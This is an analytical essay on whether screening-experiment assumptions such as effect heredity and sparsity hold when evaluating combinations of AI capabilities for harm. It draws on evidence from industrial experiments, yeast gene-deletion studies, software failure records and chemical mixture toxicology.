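| Parents of an active interaction | Li and colleagues (own calculation) | Weese and colleagues, ordinary test | Weese and colleagues, adjusted test |
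|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | 70% | 65% | 69% |
| One active | 28% | 30% | 25% |
| Neither active | 2% | 5% | 6% |

The two surveys agree closely, considering how differently the experiments were designed. In both, roughly a third of the active interactions break strong heredity, and only a few per cent break weak heredity. Yu and Joseph cite both surveys as support for the heredity principles. This is fair for heredity as a tendency and for weak heredity as a working rule, but it overstates the support for strong heredity, which Lejeune Herman and colleagues and others impose without exceptions.

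Applying the conversion in the other direction to the later survey, with the adjusted test and again assuming independence, implies that about 41% of pairs with two active parents interact, compared with 8% of pairs with one and 4% of pairs with none (own calculations). The 4% is almost nine times the 0.48% of Li and colleagues. If these rates carried over to a setting where 10% of main effects are active, about 65% of active pairs would have no active parent. This result is fragile because the underlying share of 6% has a standard error of three percentage points, and the adjusted test still produces enough false alarms to account for much of that share. The two surveys' results are consistent for the experiments they cover, but the sparse case remains very uncertain.

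Quadratic effects help explain why an important factor can lack a main effect. Weese and colleagues illustrate their method with an experiment on lipase, an enzyme that bacteria produced in a salt solution. Enzyme activity averaged 3.24 at the middle salt level and 2.1 and 2.4 at the two extremes. Salt clearly mattered, but the rise and the fall nearly cancelled out, so the estimated main-effect coefficient was 0.016, indistinguishable from zero. A screen that compared only one low setting with one high setting could easily have dropped salt from the study.

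When Weese and colleagues also counted quadratic effects as parents, the share of active interactions without any active parent fell from 5% to 3% with the ordinary test, and from 6% to 1% with the adjusted test. In these experiments, at least one of two interacting factors almost always had a detectable effect of its own. This is the most favorable result for heredity in either survey, but evaluators of AI systems can make little use of it, because a capability that is either off or on has no middle level and therefore no quadratic effect. The result could help with capabilities that come in degrees, such as the length of a system's memory or the number of copies working in parallel, if evaluators test at least three levels.

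Weese and colleagues also note that their results apply only to published experiments that reported all their data, and that studies with dull results may never have reached a journal. In 89 of the 255 responses where they could check, or about a third (own calculation), a model with main effects, two-factor interactions and quadratic effects missed the data by more than noise could explain. Interactions among three or more factors could be the reason, but so could curves more complicated than quadratic ones, and the survey provides no way to tell which.

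People who run screening experiments in industry have complained about strong heredity for some time. Draguljić, Dean and colleagues, in *Screening Strategies in the Presence of Interactions*, write that it fails "quite frequently" in practical applications. They cite three applied studies, including an experiment at Jaguar Cars on starting engines in the cold and a study at the chemical company Lubrizol of how ingredients in motor oil affect friction. Three cases are enough to show that experienced engineers encounter these failures, but not to estimate a rate, and people are more likely to write up an unexpected interaction than its absence. Still, if about 30% of active interactions break strong heredity, "quite frequently" is a reasonable description. Draguljić and colleagues concluded that screening should include two-factor interactions from the first stage.

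They also define an active effect differently, as one that exceeds a threshold, which experts set at the smallest difference in the response that would matter to them. Under this definition, heredity can hold at one threshold and fail at another. Suppose A has an effect of 10, and B and the interaction between A and B each have an effect of 20 (own example). With a threshold of 5, all three are active and strong heredity holds. With a threshold of 15, A is inactive and only weak heredity holds. An evaluator who ignores small changes in a rate of harm is choosing a higher threshold, and that choice alone can make a case that satisfied strong heredity violate it.

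### Gene deletions in yeast

The surveys cover a few hundred responses, all from experiments on preselected factors. Yeast geneticists have tested millions of gene combinations with hardly any preselection. Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes. In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016), Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues built more than 23 million *double mutants*, strains in which two genes are deleted or impaired, and measured how well each grew. For essential genes, which yeast cannot live without, they used versions that work only partly at a certain temperature.

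Geneticists usually multiply effects on growth instead of adding them. If one deletion reduces growth to 90% of normal and another to 80%, they expect the double mutant to grow at 72%. The interaction is *negative* if the strain grows clearly worse than expected and *positive* if it grows better. Costanzo and colleagues found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, which is roughly 2.4% and 1.5% of the strains tested (own calculations). That is sparser than the 11% of pairs in Li and colleagues' table, although the criteria differ. Testing nearly all the genes instead of a shortlist should give lower rates.

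The effect of deleting one gene counts as a solo effect here, because it is measured against a normal cell with nothing missing. Genes with large solo effects did interact more. Essential genes had five times as many interactions as other genes. More generally, Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018) report in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions* that the more a single deletion slows growth, the more interactions the gene tends to have. So something like heredity holds in yeast as a tendency.

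The heredity assumption does not hold as a strict rule in yeast, where it has many exceptions. About 1,000 yeast genes are essential, meaning that the yeast dies without any one of them, and deleting any one of roughly 1,000 others slows growth. Deleting any one of the remaining 4,000 or so has no noticeable effect under standard laboratory conditions (own calculation). Yet geneticists know of about 10,000 pairs of nonessential genes in which the yeast survives the loss of either gene but dies or barely grows without both. They call this *synthetic lethality*. It occurs in about one in 1,250 of the possible pairs of nonessential genes (own calculation). An experimenter who tested only combinations of genes whose individual loss is lethal would find none of these pairs.

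Kuzmin and colleagues used these pairs to estimate how few genes a yeast cell could live with. Only about 20% of the genes are essential when deleted one at a time, but they estimate that a minimal set would contain more than 70% of all genes once two-gene interactions are taken into account. With three-gene interactions included, the cell might need close to the whole genome to grow normally. Researchers building a minimal genome for the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* had the same problem, and got a living cell only after they resolved lethal combinations of genes that were dispensable one at a time. In both organisms, the results of single-gene tests, though correct, were very misleading about which genes could be removed together.

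#### Three genes at a time

Kuzmin and colleagues then tested triple mutants. They combined each of 151 gene pairs, and 31 more for validation, with about 1,200 other mutations. They also tested the double mutants involved, to distinguish three-gene interactions from the combined effect of two-gene ones.

| | Strains tested | Negative interactions | Share (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double mutants | 410,399 | 9,363 | 2.3% |
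| Triple mutants | 195,666 | 3,196 | 1.6% |

Three-gene interactions were also about 25% weaker on average. The 151 pairs were not a random sample, so Kuzmin and colleagues adjusted for the pairs' properties when extrapolating to the whole genome. They estimated that about 3% of pairs and 1% of triples interact, which fits effect hierarchy. But there are 36 billion possible triples and only 18 million pairs, so they expect roughly 100 million three-gene interactions, about 100 times the number of two-gene interactions.

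Under effect hierarchy, interacting triples can still outnumber interacting pairs, even in a short list of capabilities, because there are more triples to begin with. Twenty capabilities form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so if 3% of pairs and 1% of triples interacted, there would be about six interacting pairs and eleven interacting triples (own calculation). The actual rates for capabilities are unknown, but an evaluator who stops at pairs because triples interact less often may be leaving out the larger group.

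The experiment also tests a form of heredity for triples. About two-thirds of the three-gene interactions made an existing two-gene interaction worse. The other third had no counterpart among the two-gene interactions that Kuzmin and colleagues measured as a control. That third appears to violate even weak heredity, which requires a chain of active effects leading up to a three-factor interaction. Some of these cases will be errors, because Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that their method misses about 40% of real interactions, so it may have missed a two-gene interaction. But about half of the 151 pairs were chosen because they already interacted, which raises the share of triples that contain an interacting pair. If 3% of pairs interact, only about 9% of randomly chosen triples would contain an interacting pair (own calculation). The share of three-gene interactions without such a pair could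 well be higher across the whole genome.

Here too, larger effects at a lower level went with more interactions at the next. Gene pairs had many more three-gene interactions if their double mutants grew poorly or if at least one of the genes was essential. *Predicting and explaining the impact of genetic disruptions and interactions* gives similar evidence from computer models built to predict which triple deletions would interact. The growth of the single mutants was among the most useful inputs, along with what the genes do and how closely they are connected.

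The totals depend on the formula used to calculate interactions. Kuzmin and colleagues multiplied the growth rates of the single mutants to get an expected value, then subtracted it from the observed growth, with corrections for the two-gene interactions. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* calls this measure "chimeric" and recalculates the interactions for 189,340 triples with a purely multiplicative formula. It also draws on a second study by Kuzmin and colleagues, which reported 2,466 negative interactions among 256,861 triples, or about 1% (own calculation). As with the choice between solo and averaged effects, a different formula may change the list of interactions even though the measured growth of the strains is the same.

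Geneticists have also found much larger combinations. Taylor and Ehrenreich (2014), in *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait*, studied an unusual colony shape that appeared among the offspring of a yeast cross. They traced it to five places in the genome and identified a gene at each whose deletion made the trait disappear. The trait needed all five together. *Highly Combinatorial Genetic Interaction Analysis Reveals a Multi-Drug Transporter Influence Network* mentions reported cases with four, five, seven and more than twenty genes. These individual discoveries don't show how common such combinations are, but they rule out any general claim that interactions stop at two or three factors.

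#### How far does yeast resemble a set of capabilities?

Yeast is in one respect a useful comparison for an evaluator with a long list of unremarkable capabilities. Geneticists tested almost every gene, including thousands that seemed unimportant on their own, so the results are free of the shortlisting that affects the industrial surveys.

However, a geneticist removes parts from a working cell, whereas an evaluator adds capabilities to a system. When two deletions are lethal only together, it is often because each gene can do the other's job. The closest parallel in AI is a pair of redundant safeguards, where removing either one has no visible effect and removing both allows the harm. A harm that requires several capabilities at once is more like the colony shape that Taylor and Ehrenreich studied. The yeast experiments therefore show that solo effects can be a poor guide to combinations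 in a complex system, but there is little reason to apply the figure of 2% or 3% of pairs to AI capabilities.

### Software failures

For software, researchers have counted how many conditions had to occur together to cause each known failure. A failure needs two conditions if, for example, a program crashes only when a file is very large and a certain setting is on. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, compared failure records from several kinds of software. Four of the collections were distributed as follows, with each figure showing the share of failures that a given number of conditions, or fewer, was enough to trigger:

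| Conditions needed, at most | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 | | 99% | 96% | |
| 6 | | 100% | 100% | |

Most failures needed only one or two conditions, and none in the table needed more than six, which is a kind of hierarchy. Kuhn and colleagues point out that if no failure needs more than a certain number of conditions, testing every combination of that size is almost as good as testing everything, at least for programs whose inputs have few possible values and whose behaviour does not depend on long sequences of events.

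One-at-a-time testing does much worse, because between 32% and 71% of the failures needed at least two conditions (own calculation). These were most of the failures in the web browser. A tester who starts from settings that work and changes one condition at a time would miss such failures unless the starting settings happened to include the other conditions. Even testing all pairs would miss 30% of the failures in the web server.

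The counts do not directly test heredity, because they do not show whether each condition had an effect of its own. A condition involved in a two-condition crash may also slow the program down or cause other errors by itself. Even if neither condition has any effect alone, a factorial screen with enough runs could still find the failure, as in the 12-run example of a harm that needs A and B together.

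These failures are closer in form to dangerous combinations of capabilities than the industrial experiments are. Their conditions are mostly discrete, like a capability that is off or on, and a crash either happens or does not, like many of the harms that evaluators look for. In a factory, changing a temperature or concentration usually changes the response gradually.

But the records contain only failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed. Testers and users find a failure that needs one condition much sooner than one that needs eight, which may go untriggered for years. No recorded failure needed more than six conditions, but undiscovered ones may need more. People who want to misuse an AI system can also search for rare combinations, which software users meet only by accident, so a combination that almost never arises in ordinary use may matter far more than its frequency suggests.

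## How can capabilities that look harmless alone be dangerous together?

People may call a capability unremarkable for three reasons: the system scores poorly on a test of it, it causes no harm when it is the only capability switched on (its solo effect is zero), or it is missing from lists of capabilities that people consider dangerous. Often only some of these reasons apply. A system may translate almost perfectly, yet translation does no harm by itself and few people would list it as a danger. Finding flaws in software is on many such lists, but a particular system may hardly ever succeed at it.

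A system with a low score fails in most attempts, but a single success may be enough to cause harm. If a system succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (own calculation).

If nobody lists a capability, it never becomes a factor in an experiment, so it has the same setting in every run. If it is always off, a harm that requires it cannot occur, and no analysis of the results will reveal that harm. If it is always on, the harm can occur, but the results apply only to systems that have the capability. Assuming heredity and sparsity doesn't help, because those assumptions concern only the factors the experimenter varies.

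Of the reasons a capability can look harmless alone, a solo effect of zero bears most directly on heredity. Several different patterns of harm can produce zero or very small solo effects, and they do not all break the same assumptions.

### Harms that need every capability in a set

A *conjunctive hazard* is a harm that occurs only when every capability in a set is present. For a set of $k$ capabilities, let the response be 1 if all of them are present and 0 otherwise. When $k > 1$, every solo effect is zero, so an evaluator who tests the capabilities one at a time will see no harm, however often they repeat the tests.

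A balanced factorial experiment runs every combination of the $k$ capabilities equally often. Harm never occurs when capability A is off, and when A is on, it occurs in just one of the $2^{k-1}$ settings of the other capabilities. The main effect of A is therefore $1/2^{k-1}$.

The interactions turn out to have the same size. Code off as −1 and on as +1, so that $(1+x_i)/2$ is 1 when capability $i$ is on and 0 when it is off. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, use products of such terms to pick out a single combination. Here the product has to pick out the combination with everything on:

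$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1+x_i}{2} = \frac{1}{2^k} \sum_{S} \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

The sum runs over all $2^k$ subsets $S$ of the capabilities, including the empty set, which gives the constant term. Every coefficient is $1/2^k$. An effect is twice its coefficient in this coding, so all $2^k - 1$ effects equal $1/2^{k-1}$.

The last column of the table shows roughly how many runs it takes before a main effect is twice its standard error, if harm also occurs in 5% of the other runs for unrelated reasons (own calculations).

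| Capabilities needed | Number of effects | Size of each effect without noise | Runs needed with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.25 | 36 |
| 5 | 31 | 0.0625 | 330 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.002 | 225,000 |

Strong heredity holds in every row, because each interaction appears alongside the main effects of all its factors. But all the effects are the same size, so effect sparsity fails within the set because none can be ignored, and effect hierarchy fails because the main effects are no larger than the interaction among all $k$ capabilities. If on and off are coded as 1 and 0 instead, the model of the same hazard has a single term, $x_1x_2 \cdots x_k$, so sparsity holds but heredity fails, because the model has none of that term's lower-order effects.

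Factor sparsity can still hold. If five out of 20 capabilities form the dangerous set, the other 15 have no effects, and a screen only has to find the five, which is feasible with a few hundred runs. If the set contains ten capabilities, a few hundred runs would probably show no active effects, so heredity would not help find the hazard even though it holds.

Real capabilities also fail some of the time, which makes the effects even smaller. If each of five capabilities works in 70% of runs, independently of the others, harm occurs in only 17% of the runs with all five on, and every effect falls from 0.0625 to about 0.011 (own calculations). Even a well-designed factorial experiment can miss a conjunctive hazard when scores are this low.

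A list of capabilities may contain several dangerous sets. In *Influence as soft sparsity*, Biau (2026) discusses a standard pattern called "Tribes", which divides the factors into blocks and gives a response of 1 if at least one block is complete. If 20 capabilities form five blocks of four, each capability has a main effect of about 0.097. The effect would be 0.125 if there were only one block, but it is smaller here because another complete block has sometimes already caused the harm (own calculations). Even factor sparsity fails in this case, because all 20 capabilities matter equally. If some look weaker in an evaluator's estimates, the difference is due to noise and is not a reason to drop them.

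Some harms may need only some of the capabilities in a set. O'Donnell and Tan work out an example with a majority among three factors. If harm occurs when at least two of three capabilities are present, each solo effect is zero and each main effect is 0.5. The three-factor interaction is −0.5, but all the two-factor interactions are zero (own calculations from their formula). An evaluator who looks for three-factor interactions only where a pair already interacts would miss this one. For hazards that involve more than two capabilities, active main effects may not be enough to guide a search that builds up from pairs.

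### Weak effects that add up

A combination can also be dangerous when its capabilities don't interact. Suppose that each capability adds 2.5 to the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of harm, and that the log-odds are −6 with every capability off.

| Capabilities on | Log-odds | Probability of harm | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% | |
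| 1 | −3.5 | 2.9% | 2.7 |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 82% | 55 |

The effects add in log-odds, yet the second capability raises the probability about nine times as much as the first. Adding the two solo effects to the baseline would predict a probability of 5.6% for the pair, but the actual probability is 27%. The curve that converts log-odds to probability is almost flat when the probability is near zero and steep in the middle, so the first capability moves the system along the flat part to a point where the second has a large effect.

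Whether the two capabilities interact here depends on the scale. In log-odds there are two main effects and no interaction. In probabilities, averaged over the other capability's settings, the main effects are 13 points each and the interaction is 11 points (own calculations). Strong heredity holds on both scales. Boss, Rix and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Integrative Group LASSO (HiGLASSO) Framework for Analyzing Environmental Mixtures*, warn of a related problem, that an analyst who ignores the curvature of individual effects may report interactions that don't exist. The choice of scale hardly matters for safety, because a harm with a probability of 27% is equally bad whether or not the capabilities are said to interact.

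An evaluator who tests one capability at a time could still predict the 27% if they knew that the effects add up in log-odds. But they would need accurate estimates of very low probabilities. With one capability on, there is a 41% chance of seeing no harm in 30 trials (own calculation). If that happens, the evaluator cannot estimate the log-odds from the observed rate, because the logarithm of zero is not finite.

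The problem grows with the number of weak contributors. If eight capabilities each add only 0.6 to the log-odds, any one alone raises the probability of harm from 0.25% to 0.45%, a change that few evaluations would detect. All eight together raise it to 23%. In a balanced factorial experiment, each capability's main effect is 2 percentage points, about ten times its effect alone (own calculations).

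#### The mixture experiments

Toxicologists have demonstrated this pattern in the laboratory, also with eight contributors. In *Something from "Nothing"*, Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) used yeast cells engineered to respond to estrogens to study eight chemicals that imitate the hormone, including bisphenol A and several parabens. They first measured how the response to each chemical rose with its concentration, then mixed the chemicals in proportion to their potency so that no single one would dominate.

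Each chemical's concentration in the mixture was below two common safety markers. One is the *no-observed-effect concentration*, the highest tested concentration without a statistically significant effect. The other is the concentration that produces 1% of the maximum effect. In *Endocrine Disruption*, a talk about the experiment, Kortenkamp explains that the team used each chemical at half of its 1% concentration. The expected individual responses were too small to measure, but the mixture had a substantial effect.

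Silva and colleagues compared this effect with predictions from several methods. *Effect summation* adds up the individual responses. *Independent action* assumes that each chemical has its own independent chance of causing the effect. *Concentration addition* adds up the doses, after adjusting for potency, and treats the total as a dose of a single chemical. The first two methods clearly underestimated the response to the mixture, while concentration addition predicted it very well.

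A simplified example shows why adding doses can give a larger effect than adding responses. Suppose all eight chemicals have the same response curve, $d^2/(1+d^2)$, where $d$ is the dose relative to the one that gives half the maximum effect. At half the dose that produces 1% of the maximum effect, each chemical produces 0.25%, and the eight responses sum to 2%. Adding the doses instead gives four times the 1% dose, which produces 14%. With the shallower curve $d/(1+d)$, the two methods nearly agree, at 4.0% for adding responses and 3.9% for adding doses (own calculations). So the excess depends on the response curving upward at low doses, as the probability of harm does in the log-odds example.

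For this reason, Kortenkamp insists that the result is additive, not synergistic. If the team had used effect summation, they would have wrongly concluded that the chemicals enhanced one another. He also points out that "no observed effect" does not mean no effect. For one pesticide, the fitted curve showed a response of 9% of the maximum at the no-observed-effect concentration. Similarly, an evaluator who finds no significant difference between a system with a capability and one without it has not shown that the capability has no effect.

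In a second experiment, Kortenkamp's group mixed eleven weak chemicals with estradiol, a natural estrogen. The weak chemicals had no measurable effect individually, but together they almost doubled the hormone's effect. The mixture resembles an AI system that already has one dangerous capability and gains many minor ones.

#### How far the chemical evidence goes

Tests on yeast cells are very simple, and Kortenkamp agreed with a questioner that results from one kind of test do not carry over to whole animals. But Brian, Harris and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish*, found a similar result in live fathead minnows. Five estrogenic chemicals acted together at concentrations that had no detectable effect individually. Chemicals that work in different ways can also act together. *Synergistic Disruption of External Male Sex Organ Development* describes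 a mixture of four chemicals that interfere with male hormones by different mechanisms. At doses where none had shown an adverse effect alone, the mixture altered a measure of sexual development, although it did not appreciably raise the rate of malformations.

Stronger-than-additive effects, or synergy, are less common. Cedergreen (2014), in *Quantifying Synergy*, reviewed mixtures of two chemicals and counted synergy when the actual effective concentration differed at least twofold from the predicted one. By this standard, synergy occurred in 7% of 194 pesticide mixtures, 3% of 21 metal mixtures and 26% of 136 mixtures of antifoulants, which keep organisms from growing on ships. Most of the concern about chemical mixtures therefore does not require synergy, because additive effects are often enough.

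But addition needs enough contributors at high enough doses. *Mind the gap* considers 22 chemicals that block male hormones, at the average concentrations in human blood. Their total was 48 times too low for a 10% effect, which would have required 1,056 such chemicals at similar levels. At high-end concentrations, it was only 2.6 times too low. *The "EU chemicals strategy for sustainability" questions regulatory toxicology* goes further and argues that no report shows harm of wider relevance from chance mixtures below regulatory limits. This claim is about the mixtures people actually encounter, and it doesn't contradict the laboratory results.

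These experiments are evidence of a general mechanism, but they don't measure how often it occurs among AI capabilities. Several estrogenic chemicals can act on the same receptor, so more of one can make up for less of another. Some capabilities may be interchangeable in this way, for example if they provide the same information by different means. Others are not, because when harm requires every capability in a set, more of the others cannot make up for a missing one.

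### Effects that cancel

In the cases so far, the main effects are small but not zero. They can vanish entirely if a capability raises the harm in some settings and lowers it equally in others. The simplest case is a harm that occurs when exactly one of two capabilities is on:

| | B off | B on |
|---|---|---|
| A off | 0 | 1 |
| A on | 1 | 0 |

Neither capability has a main effect, as in the 12-run example where only the AB interaction affected the response. The interaction is −1 (own calculations). Because it has no active parent, it violates both strong and weak heredity. The effects are still as sparse as they can be, with only one of the three active.

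Geneticists study this pattern under the name *pure epistasis*, a joint effect of genes that have no main effects. *An omnibus permutation test on ensembles of two-locus analyses* gives a model in which a person's risk of disease depends on two genes, each with three possible variants:

| | BB | Bb | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 0 | 4K |
| Aa | 0 | 2K | 0 |
| aa | 4K | 0 | 0 |

If a quarter of people have each outer variant and half have the middle one, the average risk in every row and column is K (own calculation). The average risk is then the same for every variant of either gene, so looking at one gene at a time reveals nothing. *GAMETES* also separates *nested* interactions, in which some smaller group of the genes interacts too, from *strict* ones, in which no smaller group of two or more helps to predict the disease. If an interaction is both pure and strict, a search that builds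 up from smaller groups has no smaller effects to guide it.

Researchers built these models for simulations, so they don't show that such patterns occur in nature, but there is some evidence from animals. *Interaction models matter* compares the usual model of gene interactions, which multiplies the two settings, with an "exclusive or" model like the first table above. In rats, more pairs reached significance under the "exclusive or" model than under the usual one, and only 16 pairs did so under both. A pair that fits the "exclusive or" model may still have main effects, so these counts don't measure how common pure epistasis is.

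Statisticians disagree about how seriously to take exact cancellation. In *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions*, Hao and Zhang (2015) examine Berwin Turlach's well-known counterexample to two-stage screening, in which the response depends on $(X_1 - 0.5)^2$ and $X_1$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The response's fall and rise cancel, as they nearly did for salt in the lipase experiment, so a screen would miss $X_1$ even with unlimited data. Hao and Zhang consider the example "too special to be representative", because replacing 0.5 with any other number gives $X_1$ a main effect.

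The cancellation in the table is just as delicate. If B is on in a share $q$ of the runs, the average effect of A is $1 - 2q$, which is zero only when $q$ is one half. With B on in a quarter of the runs, it would be 0.5 (own calculations). However, a balanced screening design does turn B on in half of the runs. Even a partial cancellation can hide A's effect if the remaining main effect is too small to distinguish from noise.

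#### Can cancellation hide a dangerous pair?

In the first table, A and B each cause harm alone, so the harm is easy to find by testing one capability at a time. Having both is as safe as having neither, so the table does not show two capabilities that are dangerous together.

This is true of any pair whose main effects both vanish. Write $r_0$, $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_{AB}$ for the responses with neither, A, B and both on. The two main effects add up to

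$$\frac{(r_A - r_0) + (r_{AB} - r_B)}{2} + \frac{(r_B - r_0) + (r_{AB} - r_A)}{2} = r_{AB} - r_0$$

If both main effects are zero, the pair is exactly as harmful as the baseline. If the pair raises the harm by 20 points, at least one of the two capabilities must have a main effect of 10 points or more. When the experiment includes other capabilities, the responses are averaged over their settings, which may dilute the rise, but the relation still holds (own derivation). A balanced screen with enough runs would therefore detect at least one member of a dangerous pair.

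It might miss the other member. In the next example the responses are harmful results per 100 trials, with made-up numbers:

| | B off | B on |
|---|---|---|
| A off | 10 | 2 |
| A on | 12 | 20 |

A might be the ability to act without a person's approval, and B might be better planning. Better planning prevents accidents in a system that needs approval for everything, but it makes a system that acts independently more effective at doing harm. The main effect is 10 for A and zero for B, and their interaction is 8 (own calculations). This violates strong heredity but not weak heredity.

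Testing one capability at a time is misleading here too. Alone, A seems to add only 2 harmful results and B seems to remove 8, so adding their effects would predict 4 for the pair, but the actual figure is 20. A two-stage screen would keep A and drop B. If B then stays off in the second stage, the highest rate observed is 12. This example is more worrying than complete cancellation because the combination is the most dangerous setting and neither method finds it.

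Danger from three capabilities can be even harder to detect. Suppose the harm rate is 10% when none or one of them is on, zero when any two are on, and 20% when all three are on. All the solo effects and main effects are zero, but the full set doubles the harm rate (own calculations). Weak heredity fails here. Whenever three capabilities are dangerous together but have no solo or main effects, each pair must lower the harm rate from the baseline by exactly as much as all three together raise it. It is difficult to think of a mechanism that would produce this pattern.

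### Do capabilities ever reduce harm?

Changes in harm can cancel out in a capability's main effect only if the capability raises harm in some settings and lowers it in others. This cannot happen with a *monotone hazard*, a harm that adding a capability never removes. The main effect is the average of these changes, so if none is negative and at least one is positive, the main effect is positive.

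O'Donnell and Tan prove the corresponding result for responses with two possible values, and Biau states it for any response between 0 and 1. So in a monotone hazard, every capability that ever matters has a main effect above zero, and an interaction always has active parents if the experiment is large enough. *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) notes that the two-valued result extends to functions in which each factor either never lowers the response or never raises it, so it also covers safeguards that always reduce harm.

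The guarantee is limited because main effects can be very small. For an all-or-nothing hazard that depends on $k$ capabilities, the smallest possible main effect is $1/2^{k-1}$, which occurs when the hazard requires all $k$ together. Biau also finds that learning a monotone response in full takes an enormous amount of data. Even if the sum of the main effects is limited, the worst-case error shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the number of observations.

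Dangerous combinations of AI capabilities may be monotone, meaning that adding a capability never reduces the worst harm a skilled and determined user can achieve. One argument for this is that a system can usually leave a capability unused. An agent with a web browser can keep it closed and still do whatever it could do without one. A person who wants to cause harm can also tell the system to ignore any tool that gets in the way. If the argument holds, a test with every capability turned on should reveal whether any such hazard exists.

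Adding a capability to an AI system can lower its measured rate of harm, even if the worst outcome it could produce stays the same. Evaluators usually measure what a system does in a set of trials, and a new capability may change what the system tends to do. Better understanding of requests may help it recognise and refuse harmful ones. A suitable tool may remove the need for a risky workaround. An extra tool may also distract the system, so that it fails at a harmful task it would otherwise have completed.

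The argument from unused capabilities also fits tools better than skills. A developer can add or remove a browser without changing the underlying model, but further training that adds a skill may also change other behaviour, and there may be no way to switch off the skill and restore the earlier behaviour.

Monotonicity, the assumption that adding a capability never lowers harm, is a reasonable starting point for deliberate misuse, provided that evaluators work as hard as a real attacker to get the best performance out of every combination. It is a poor assumption for accidents and for harms that depend on the system's tendencies. Even there, strong heredity fails only if a capability raises harm in some combinations and lowers it in others by nearly the same amount overall. A capability that always lowers harm, or that raises it much more than it lowers it, still has a clear main effect.

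### Which assumptions fail

The table compares the patterns, using averaged effects and assuming enough runs to detect every effect that is not zero (own calculations).

| Pattern of harm | Active effects | Strong heredity | Weak heredity | Does testing one at a time reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All $k$ capabilities needed | All $2^k - 1$ | Holds | Holds | No |
| Two effects that add in log-odds | 3 of 3 (2 of 3 in log-odds) | Holds | Holds | Only with many trials and the right scale |
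| Planning and independent action | 2 of 3 | Fails | Holds | No |
| Exactly one of two | 1 of 3 | Fails | Fails | Yes |
| Pairs protect, all three harm | 4 of 7 | Fails | Fails | No |

Effect sparsity fails most clearly in the conjunctive case, where harm requires all the capabilities together. It also fails for the two additive effects when the response is measured as a probability, but the interaction disappears when the response is measured in log-odds.

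The conjunctive and additive cases have the simplest mechanisms, and neither violates heredity in a balanced factorial design. Testing one capability at a time misses these hazards, but an evaluator could find many of them by varying several capabilities together. The exception is large conjunctive sets, whose effects are too small to detect in any realistic number of runs. Strong heredity fails when a capability's effect changes direction, which is most plausible for harms that depend on what a system tends to do. Weak heredity is the hardest assumption for a really dangerous combination to violate, and no pair can violate it unless the increase in harm is itself too small to detect.

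## Do the reasons for these assumptions carry over to AI capabilities?

The surveys found heredity to be a strong tendency, but the experiments they covered varied temperatures and ingredients, not AI capabilities. Whether to expect the same tendency in AI systems depends on why it holds in those experiments.

Some of the usual reasons are only about convenience. Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2013), in *A lasso for hierarchical interactions*, point out that a model obeying heredity reuses the same factors, so its user has fewer to measure. When they classified olive oils by their fatty acids, models with five terms needed four of the eight acids under strong heredity and six without it. An evaluator would also like to monitor fewer capabilities, but that does not make heredity true. The other reasons are about how systems behave or how experimenters choose their factors.

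### Small steps around a known setting

An engineer usually starts from a process that works and changes each setting a little. If the response $f$ is smooth, raising two settings $a$ and $b$ by a small amount $h$ gives approximately

$$f(a+h,\,b+h) \approx f + h\,(f_a + f_b) + h^2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}f_{aa} + f_{ab} + \tfrac{1}{2}f_{bb}\right)$$

where the subscripts denote derivatives. The separate effects shrink in proportion to $h$, while the interaction, $f_{ab}$, shrinks with $h^2$. Halving the steps halves the separate effects and quarters the interaction.

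Suppose that A and B each multiply the response. If each raises it by 10%, the averaged interaction is about 5% of either main effect. If each raises it tenfold, the figure is 82% (own calculations). The factors combine by the same rule in both cases, so the difference comes only from how much each one raises the response.

Yu and Joseph give a more formal version. They show that a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over smooth functions in which similar settings tend to give similar responses, implies both effect hierarchy and effect heredity. This is because an interaction's variance is smaller than its parents' variances and proportional to their product. For two-level factors, let $\rho$ be the correlation between the responses with a factor off and on. The typical size of an interaction, relative to a parent main effect, is then $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)}$. This ratio is 0.23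 for $\rho$ = 0.9, but 0.90 for $\rho$ = 0.1 (own derivation). Hierarchy almost disappears when a step is so large that the response before it barely helps predict the response after it.

The heredity assumption also weakens, because in this model an interaction is related to its parents only through the values of $\rho$. If an evaluator already knows that both steps are large, finding that A has no main effect is not evidence against an interaction between A and B (own derivation).

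Many capabilities change in large steps. A system either has a web browser or does not, so no smaller change can be tested first. Skills can also jump from one model to the next. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, combined five benchmarks into one score, scaled so that the weakest of 19 models gets 0 and the strongest gets 100. Of four models released before the end of 2024, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 14, GPT-4 scored 58, GPT-4o scored 86 and o1-preview scored 100. The step from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4 alone covers 44% of the range (own calculation).

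Whether first-order terms dominate also depends on the starting point. *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box* summarises his view that they are likely to dominate early in an investigation, when the experimenter suspects that considerable improvement is possible. On a hillside far from the summit, the slope matters more than the curvature. However, an evaluator often starts with a system that rarely causes harm, where the response is nearly flat but could rise a long way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, models each benchmark's score as an S-shaped function of general capability. If harm follows a similar curve, an evaluator can infer little about effects higher up the curve from small effects near the bottom, as in the log-odds example.

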